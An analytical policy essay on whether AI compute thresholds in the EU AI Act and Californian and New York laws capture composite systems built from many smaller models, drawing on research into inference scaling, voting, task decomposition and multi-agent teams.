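New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a small model could be covered because of the large model it was distilled from, which is the opposite of the European approach. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, including a $500 million revenue test. Illinois's SB 315 is similar.

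An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered a large model inside an agent but not a group of small models. Its safety duties extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, including a copy "combined with other software", but a covered model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold.

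### The three cases under both laws

The table applies these rules to the firm with 10,000 copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, the individual who links five downloaded models, and the fifty firms whose agents trade with one another. It assumes the Commission has designated none of the models.

| Case | EU rules for models | EU rules for systems | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-firm | One model at 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, however many copies run. Its provider has the ordinary general-purpose duties | Depend on the task; strict if the copies screen job applicants, for example | Does not apply; the model has less than 1% of the threshold compute |
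| Open-weight | Five models at 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each developer has the ordinary duties, with exemptions for open-source releases | Depend on the purpose; purely personal use is largely exempt | Does not apply; even the sum, 1.5 × 10^25, is 15% of the threshold |
| Many-owners | A separate total for each model | Each firm answers for its own agent | Applies only to a developer whose own model exceeds 10^26 FLOP |

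In the single-firm case, the AI Act may still cover a model that the firm trained itself and never released, as Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The European Commission treats a model as being on the market if a firm uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects people's rights. If the firm downloaded the model instead, the original developer is normally the provider, and the firm has only the duties that apply to systems.

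The California column would change little if the state added up the training compute of linked models, because an individual would need to link 34 models of 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pass 10^26. Four such models would be enough to pass the European threshold.

### The case for counting one model at a time

Current rules already reach many composite systems through one of their component models. For example, both models in the version of its Research feature that Anthropic described probably exceeded the European threshold. The provider of such a model has to consider how it behaves as an agent, however many other models it works with. Developers of commercial products have a good reason to put a strong model in charge, because planning a task and judging the results are often the hardest parts. As long as they do, a regulator who monitors the strongest models will also learn about many of the systems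 built around them.

This depends on where the threshold is set. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold in the coming months, which would bring more composite systems under the rules. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Claude Opus 4 would stay above it and Claude Sonnet 4 would fall below. A system made only of models like Sonnet 4 would then no longer attract regulators' attention because of its component models.

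Another argument for counting each model separately is that developers can better predict their legal duties. A developer knows roughly how much compute its own model will take, but not which other models people will later connect to it. If the law added up the compute of every model in a system, a developer could acquire new duties because of what someone else built with its model. A company that combined a translation model with a search model might also cross the threshold without creating anything more dangerous than either model alone.

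Heim and Koessler describe compute thresholds as an initial filter, which can acceptably miss some cases if another mechanism catches them. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below the threshold, and the system rules cover sensitive uses. This is a reasonable defence of using compute as a first test, but a weaker defence of the whole arrangement, because designation works only if officials learn about the danger. Providers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission, as those above it do, and whoever links the models has even less contact with the AI Office.

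### What remains uncovered

The clearest gap concerns people and firms that build a capable system entirely from sub-threshold models. In Europe, the developers of those models have only the ordinary duties, and the builder's duties depend on the system's purpose. Nobody has to test in advance whether the combination can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks. Moonshot AI's original Agent Swarm is probably in this position unless the Commission designates the model behind it. Because Moonshot makes both the model and the swarm, a designation would apply to the company that controls the whole system. If an individual instead combined five models from five developers, designating one of the models would apply to its developer, not to the person who built the system.

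The European and Californian thresholds also don't reflect how many copies of a model are running, since neither includes the compute used to run them. Annex XIII lists scalability as a criterion, but the only fixed number it sets is for business users. A company that runs 10,000 copies for its own purposes might have no outside users.

The gap is wider in the United States because California's SB 53 has no equivalent of designation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Until it does, a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no obligations under the law, whatever the models can do together.

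When the models have many owners, even a perfect count of their compute would not settle whom to notify. A regulator could add up the training compute of all fifty firms' models and find a total far above 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Act places its duties on providers, and this market as a whole has no provider. No firm trained all the models, runs all of them or can see what they are doing as a group.

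## Measuring the compute of a whole system

Regulators must decide which compute to count before they can add it up across a group of models. Summed training compute is the total used to train every distinct model in the system. Three other measures describe the system while it runs: the inference compute it uses for one task, the inference compute it uses for all tasks over a period such as a year, and its running capacity, which is the number of operations its chips can perform each second. One system can rank above another on one of these measures and below it on a different one.

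### What each measure stands for

Summed training compute is a proxy for the knowledge and skill that developers have built into the system's models. A regulator can calculate it before anyone runs the system. It counts each distinct model once, so extra copies don't raise the total. It also leaves out much of the compute that developers used, because companies use most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

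Inference compute per task is a proxy for how hard the system works on a single problem. A system that tries several approaches and checks its answers can solve problems that a quick attempt would not, so this measure has the closest link to capability. But it depends on what counts as a task. If thousands of copies of a model sort documents all day, the task could be one document or the whole day's work. A rise in compute per task can also be misread. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that compute per task has risen partly because people give AI systems larger tasks, and not only because the models think longer about the same ones.

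Total inference compute over a period is a proxy for how much work a system does and how many people it may affect. For popular models, this total is very large. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) notes that running a frontier language model often takes substantially more compute over its lifetime than training it did. A regulator learns the total only after the period ends, and it can be the same for a harmless use, such as correcting spelling, as for a harmful one, such as breaking into networks.

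Running capacity is a proxy for what the operator could do at short notice, because chips used to summarise documents one day could run something quite different the next. It includes idle chips, and an inspector can estimate it by counting hardware.

### Two systems in numbers

At about two operations per active parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model in the single-firm case spends 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP on each token it reads or writes. If each of the 10,000 instances handles 100 tokens a second, the whole system runs at:

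10,000 × 100 × 1.4 × 10^10 = 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At this rate, the firm takes about 17 months to use as much compute as the model's training did, and about 23 years to use 10^25 FLOP. In theory, 45 Nvidia A100 chips could handle this workload.

For the open-weight case, suppose that each of the five downloaded models has 33 billion active parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives the 3 × 10^24 FLOP assumed earlier. If all five also run at 100 tokens a second, the two systems compare as follows:

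| Measure | Open-weight case | Single-firm case |
|---|---|---|
| Summed training compute | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Inference compute for a task that takes a day | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Total inference compute over a year | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Running capacity, if the chips are always busy | 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second |

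The individual's system embodies 24 times as much training compute, while the firm's system does more than 400 times as much computing each second.

The 23-year figure depends heavily on how much the agents read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a typical agent's request as 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. If the firm's instances each write 100 tokens a second and read 25 times as many, the 23 years fall to less than 11 months, unless the software reuses its earlier computation on the same text. Long inputs also take more compute per token, because the model compares each new token with everything before it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a formula for this extra compute. In a typical 7-billion-parameter design, with 32 layers and an internal width of 4,096, the extra compute equals the basic compute once the context reaches about 53,000 tokens.

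A large public service would reach 10^25 FLOP far sooner. According to Epoch AI, Google recently said that it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second. If a model with 32 billion active parameters processed them all, Google would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 36 hours. Much of that compute would probably go to summarising search results.

Running capacity is also hard to measure, because operations per second are often not what limits a system. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with stored data about the text so far, and they spend much of their time waiting. When Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 real test runs, chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. According to a newer finding listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold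 in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit written in FLOP per second would therefore have allowed nearly twice as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start. Epoch AI has built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It would be a better basis for a capacity threshold, but harder to write into law.

### What a summed threshold would catch and miss

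If the EU applied its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to summed training compute, the individual with five downloaded models would exceed it by half. Someone who linked only Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would be almost exactly at the threshold by Epoch AI's estimates, which are too rough to show whether the pair is above or below it.

The firm with 10,000 copies would stay well below the threshold, and would need 16 different models of the same size to cross it. Moonshot AI's original swarm would also stay below it, because its 100 or so subagents are all copies of one model, so the sum is the same as for a single chatbot. In the many-owners case, the total would change whenever a firm joined or left the market.

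A summed threshold would also be fairly easy to avoid. The individual could replace the five models with five copies of the best one and cut the total from 1.5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Copies tend to contribute less independent evidence than different models do, so the sum does reflect a real difference between the two systems. But the sum is the same whether the five models check one another's work or sit behind a router that uses one at a time.

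A more fundamental objection to adding training runs together is that scaling laws describe what happens when a single model has more parameters or learns from more data. Five developers who each train a model on largely the same web text duplicate much of the learning, and scaling laws do not imply that the five models together match one model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How far inference can replace training

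Inference matters to training thresholds because a system can make up for weaker training, within limits, by computing more when it runs. The usual estimates come from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, published in 2023. It examined several techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and searching ahead through the moves of a board game. Its authors expected these exchanges to leave performance unchanged:

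| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or very narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

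Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) brought these rates into the legal debate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They write that increasing inference compute by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) usually reduces the training compute needed by about 2 orders, and that in mathematics and coding, an increase of 5 to 6 orders reduces it by 3 to 4. Their "usually" is broader than the original report's claim, in which the first tradeoff was expected only for the tasks in the middle row. The second had been observed only in coding problems and formal proofs.

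Checking matters so much because of the arithmetic of repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Making many attempts at a task is useful only if a test suite or proof checker can pick out the correct one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a similar theoretical condition, that extra inference helps more than extra training when the scoring method is good and the task is easy enough.

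Newer measurements suggest that, at least on one test, it now takes somewhat less extra inference compute to make up for less training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14 to 1, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in compute is probably smaller still, because a model with less training usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token. If it has a third as many parameters, it needs only about five times the inference compute to make up for having a tenth of the training compute. That is below Epoch AI's old range of 10 to 100 times, but the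 data are sparse and the estimates of training compute could be well off.

The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher on every test. It also gained about five times as much from each increase in its token budget on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The smaller model tended to do relatively well on the easier tests, and a regulator would worry more about the harder ones.

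A larger experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows where extra inference is wasted. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual, let them submit answers repeatedly, and ran every task several times. They counted a task as solved if any submission was right.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
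|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software told the models whether each answer was right, but 9 points without that feedback, which a real user would rarely have. McFadyen and colleagues did not measure how much training the extra inference replaced, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the large exchange rates for coding and proofs.

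Larger token budgets help more on security tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a cyber task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. When the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that a frontier model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a sub-threshold model released next year may gain more from a large inference budget than one released today with the same training compute.

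Extra inference compute usually improves performance only up to a limit. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that many methods reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute will lift, and that getting past it takes substantial research and engineering. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year in the data. According to the essay *How well does RL scale*, 100 times more inference commonly raises a score from 20% to 80%, but some combinations of model and method level off earlier. Companies keep raising the limit, though. Ord gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

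Developers can also get past a plateau by training a model on the results of its own inference, as DeepMind did in 2017 with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program searched thousands of positions before each move. DeepMind trained the network to predict the result of the search without searching, then repeated the process with the improved network. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and even the lower rating is professional standard. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, but had not seen any laboratory make it work by late 2025. European rules would count at least some of this inference towards the new model's total compute, because it produces unpublished training data.

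A developer who expects a model to be run many times should also build it differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets a training budget of 6 × N × D and a separate budget of 2 × N × k for k attempts, then compares model sizes to find the best result. A fixed inference budget that allows one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model allows ten by a 7-billion-parameter one. The best choice was a small model trained on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The firm's 7-billion-parameter model, with more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, fits that description. The experiments covered only models below a billion parameters, so the paper's forecasts for larger ones are extrapolations. If they hold, the models best suited to running in large numbers will be small ones, which are easy to copy.

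### Combining training and inference in one number

If inference can stand in for training, a regulator could convert one into the other and apply a single threshold. An earlier version of Ord's argument, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference scores 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. This fits Ord's warning that such a model might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

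The formula assumes that a system can use all of its compute, so it can give far too high a figure if a regulator applies it carelessly to copies. Running 10,000 copies takes four orders of magnitude more inference than running one, which would put the single-firm case at about 4 × 10^26 effective FLOP, four times California's threshold. If the copies' errors overlap so much that they are worth only ten independent attempts, as in the earlier example, the figure is about 3 × 10^24. The result depends almost entirely on how much of the compute the system can use.

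Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators compare the inference compute a model uses per request with a normal level, convert the excess into training compute and add it to the model's total. In their example, a developer with a 10^24 FLOP model raises inference compute from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP per request. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and equate it to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. This puts the model at 10^26 FLOP, above the European threshold.

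Their baseline is a bigger problem than the arithmetic error. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and spends about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP on each token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would already use more than a thousand times the "normal" level. Regulators would first have to decide how long a normal answer is, and in a composite system they would also need to see the inference compute of every model that worked on the request. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge two other weaknesses. Heavy inference may be too expensive for developers to use as a loophole, and in mathematics and coding the regulator would have to monitor hundreds of small models.

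Any fixed conversion rate would also go out of date. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it suggests that tests overstate the abilities of the small models responsible for some of that fall.

Ord objects to including inference in a compute threshold. Current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, but one that included inference would regulate particular uses of them, so the same weights could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another. Ord instead suggests a two-tier threshold based on facts that are fixed when the developer releases the model. It would cover models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also those above a lower line, perhaps 10^24, if their developers had trained them to make good use of large amounts of inference.

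This would work rather well for the open-weight case, because each of the five models is above the lower line and many recent models have had training of this kind. It would miss the firm's 7-billion-parameter model, at 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Ord accepts that two tiers would be more complicated and would blur the clear line that makes compute thresholds attractive. The later version of the argument adds the option of testing what models can do with a large inference budget and regulating based on the results. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting evaluation results as a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score.

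Measuring both training and inference compute makes economic sense, however the law treats them. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out the most efficient way to divide a total compute budget between the two. If α orders of magnitude of inference can replace β orders of magnitude of training, the developer should spend α/(α + β) of the budget on training. With the rate of about 1.2 to 1 from the science test, that is 55%. A regulator who counts only training would then miss nearly half of the compute behind the system's results.

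### Whether more compute means more risk

The argument for an aggregate threshold is that more compute across a system means more risk. This is true only if the compute in the parts contributes to what the system does, the extra contribution makes the system more capable, and the extra capability makes serious harm more likely. Scaling laws give this reasoning reasonable support for a single model, but the argument is much weaker for a group of models.

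Compute may not contribute because the parts duplicate one another's learning or mistakes. Duplication can still be useful, since someone who needs one correct answer and can recognise it may benefit from a thousand identical copies. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a fixed budget over several separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model had to keep working in one software environment.

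Even compute that reaches the task can fail to improve the result, so a high total can be a sign of an inefficient system. On HealthBench, models given more than 600 times the usual budget gained almost nothing. They often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Ruiloba Portilla found that in most periods the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score.

The link between capability and harm is weakest for the measures of scale. Google's search summaries use vast amounts of compute and pose little danger of the kind these laws address, while a dangerous task can need very little compute. The hardest cyber tasks in AISI's collection took models up to 50 million tokens. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, that is about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which one A100 could in theory perform in three hours. Google's services, on the earlier assumption about model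 size, would use as much in about a twentieth of a second. Any limit on annual compute or capacity set high enough to spare ordinary businesses would miss a task this small.

These weaknesses matter less if the threshold is only an initial filter, since a later evaluation can clear five linked models that merely duplicate one another. Running many copies of one model is a more serious problem, because a threshold on summed training compute will never flag them. A regulator would need a separate trigger, based on running capacity or inference per task, to catch the firm with 10,000 instances, and nobody has yet shown at what level either measure indicates danger.

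## Whether many weaker models can do what a stronger one does

Applying compute thresholds to each model separately leaves a serious gap only if a group of weaker models can do what a stronger one does. Most experiments on teams of models cannot settle this, because they compare a team with a single copy of the same model. They show whether teamwork helps, but a regulator needs to know whether a team can match a better model, ideally at the same cost. Weaker models could do so in four ways: by trying a problem many times, by voting on the answer, by splitting a task into small steps, or by combining different skills.

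### Many attempts and a checker

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, the formula gives the 92% in the earlier example. If a strong model solves the same problem 60% of the time, the weak model needs 18 tries to match it, so it is cheaper only if each try costs less than an eighteenth as much as one by the strong model. If p falls to 0.001, the weak model needs more than 900 tries.

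The 92% figure holds only if every problem is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that the model solves half of the problems on 10% of tries and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but with 50 tries it solves only about half of the problems, and more tries cannot raise that share above half. Repetition therefore helps only on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

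*Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) for the finding that repeated sampling helps most when an automatic verifier can choose the right sample. The verifier has to be quite accurate. If a model makes 50 tries, each with a 5% chance of being correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten, it will accept on average 2.5 correct answers and almost five wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right only about a third of the time.

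In some fields, weak models can do the checking too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had smaller open models judge proofs using a set of prompts that each asked for one narrow kind of check. This raised the models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%, and in several cases they matched frontier models.

### Voting and shared errors

Without a checker, a program can take the majority answer. If three voters are each right with probability p and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability:

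3p² − 2p³

A majority vote of three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would be right 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. If models behaved like this, a large enough group of mediocre models could beat almost any single model.

In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) looked at trading signals from three models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right only 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. The correlation between the models' results was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters by the formula for effective votes given earlier.

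Adding voters does not remove errors that the voters share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause makes each member wrong more often than right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a similar limit for voting among repeated answers from one model, where the score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions, but only 15% of the time on the rest, where it usually repeats the same mistake. Its single answers average 60%, and a vote among a million of them would also score 60%. Voting does better when wrong answers are scattered over many values, because the correct answer can then win with well under half of the votes.

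Using different models may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against a third of the time by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

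Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did accurate models, even when different companies had built them with different designs. Replacing weak voters with better ones therefore improves accuracy but loses some of the benefit of voting. Kim and colleagues found that shared errors also distort grading. When one model graded others, it scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

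In a test of fifteen models on Colombian law, the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Similarly, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models marking other models' work is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. If the usual formula applies and the errors of the five models in the open-weight case are as correlated as the panel's, those five would be equivalent to about two independent votes.

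Results are more favourable in forecasting. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined the forecasts of two weaker models, weighting each by its past performance. In eight of nine groups, at least one pair matched or beat the group's stronger benchmark. But there were 97 pairs, and a real user would have to know in advance which one to trust. Combining repeated runs of one model worked less well. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested this on predicting which business ventures would succeed, and found that combining ten runs improved three models slightly but made the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, considerably worse.

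### Splitting a task into small steps

In a long task, even a small error rate per step can make failure likely. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If three models vote on every step and their errors are independent, each step is right 99.97% of the time and the whole task succeeds 97% of the time. Voting once at the end would work much less well, because most complete attempts would already contain a mistake.

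Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme. Their software keeps asking for answers to a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the errors favour one wrong answer, the chance of completing s steps without a mistake is:

[1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s)

If models get each step right 99% of the time, a million-step task has about a one-in-three chance of success when an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, and about a 99% chance when it must lead by four. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs a few more votes per step.

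Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, advanced reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks. This test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. In each call, the model received the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The software threw away answers that were badly formatted or too long, which were often signs of confused reasoning, and accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. The system made no mistakes in more than a million moves.

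This was possible because the model's errors were independent. In a preliminary trial, the researchers ran the small model twice on each of 10,000 sampled steps, and no step went wrong both times. They also estimated that even a reasoning model that made no errors would have cost more than the small model at the prices of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of execution, not insight. Every prompt contained a winning strategy, so the result does not show that small models can work out how to solve a hard problem. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle. Few real tasks come already divided into steps that each have one right answer, and it is unclear how many could be divided that way.

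On more realistic tasks, the benefit of dividing the work varies widely. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team built from the same model, in which the agents worked separately, discussed the task with each other, reported to an orchestrator, or both discussed and reported. The last two columns of the table below give each team's score relative to the single agent's.

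| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average across all teams and tasks was −0.3%. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, without waiting for each other. In the Minecraft task, an agent has to craft an object from materials, and each action changes what it can do next. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Messages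 between the agents used up effort that a single agent would have put into the task.

Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The figures for software repair and command-line tasks are less certain, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks. The comparison also somewhat favours teams, which had the same total number of working rounds as single agents but used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens.

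Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to teamwork may come from this extra computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams that had the same number of tokens for thinking, using questions that require linking several facts. Across three model families and five team designs, the single agent matched or beat the team unless something impaired its ability to use the text it was given.

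### Combining different skills

Specialist models can in principle do much better together than any of them does alone. If three models each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 40% in the other two, and a third of the questions come from each field, any one model alone scores 57%. A router that always picks the right specialist scores 90%. But if all three vote independently on every question, they score only 59%, because the two non-specialists often outvote the expert.

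*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) presented another way to combine models. Several models each propose an answer, and a final model reads the proposals and writes a new answer. The paper reported that proposals from different models consistently gave better results than repeated proposals from a single model.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using the same six open models. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares answers with reference answers. A single answer from the best model scored 53.1, the mixture of all six models scored 59.1, and combining six proposals from the best model scored 65.7. The five weaker models lowered the quality of the proposals, and this outweighed the benefit of their variety. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier paper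 drew its repeated proposals from a weaker model, which would explain the disagreement.

They then tried 13 different mixtures of three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject, repeated proposals from the specialist in that subject beat every mixture. They also combined the three subjects into one test, where mixing should have had an advantage, but only two mixtures beat repeated proposals from one model, by 0.17% and 0.35%. Combining skills seems to work mainly when something can identify the best contribution, either a router that selects models by their strengths or a program that scores their work.

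### Small models against larger ones

Direct comparisons of small and large models give mixed results, which depend largely on whether such a scoring program exists. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested models on multiple-choice questions without an outside checker. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with repeated sampling, self-correction, debate and mixtures of proposals. Every arrangement scored below 53%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% in one pass, using less compute than the largest of the 8B arrangements.

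Wunderlich and colleagues also gave the two models different roles. The score was 52.9% when the large model combined proposals from the small one, and 69.6% when the small model combined proposals from the large one. The large model could not recover good ideas that were missing from the small model's proposals. Both models date from 2024 and lack the training for long reasoning that newer models have, and the researchers note that compressing the weights may have hurt the smaller model more.

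Small models did better in machine-learning contests, where a program can score every entry. Nananukul and Kejriwal linked five models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from five companies. In each of 200 rounds, all five models rewrote the best program so far, and the highest-scoring version became the starting point for the next round. The models also shared a list of recent crashes so that each could avoid repeating the others' mistakes. In a contest to identify plants from leaf measurements, IBM's model tuned the first program, Mistral's replaced its method with a better one, and models from Google and Meta refined the result. The final program beat those written by the study's two larger models.

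Across 22 contests, the group's typical result had 16.7% less error than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3's. It was 7.1% worse than Qwen 3.5 122B's, at 75% of the cost. However, the group did not do significantly better than its best member, Qwen 3.5 9B, which cost $0.41 per contest against the group's $1.42. The main benefit of the group was that nobody had to know beforehand which small model would do best. Neither of the larger models was at the frontier. The group reached medal standard in 4 of the 22 contests, while the best agents built on frontier models do so in up to 80% of them, although they have far more time.

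Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test against the frontier in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of mid-2026. Qwen3.8-27B's main training run would have needed at least 62 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold, so the model probably falls below it. The tasks, all scored automatically, included speeding up code for AI chips, designing a structure and writing proofs that a computer can check. Each agent had 12 hours.

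The small models worked in teams of ten. Agents on a team could post their findings to a shared forum, and they had no leader or assigned roles. A team cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. On one of the proof tasks, a single Sol agent beat a single team, but for the price of five Sol agents, eight teams scored 52.0 out of 100 against Sol's 47.9. The small models beat five Sol agents at the same price on four of the eight tasks with enough data.

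Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected best of N attempts, when N is large and scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

μ + σ × √(2 × ln N)

Sol had a high average but varied little from run to run, so more runs added little. The small teams had a lower average but varied more, so the best of several runs could be much better than a typical one. The same formula explains why team size matters. A hundred agents working alone give many weak attempts, while one team of a hundred gives a single attempt. On the four tasks that included teams this large, ten teams of ten did 8% to 30% better than one team of a hundred.

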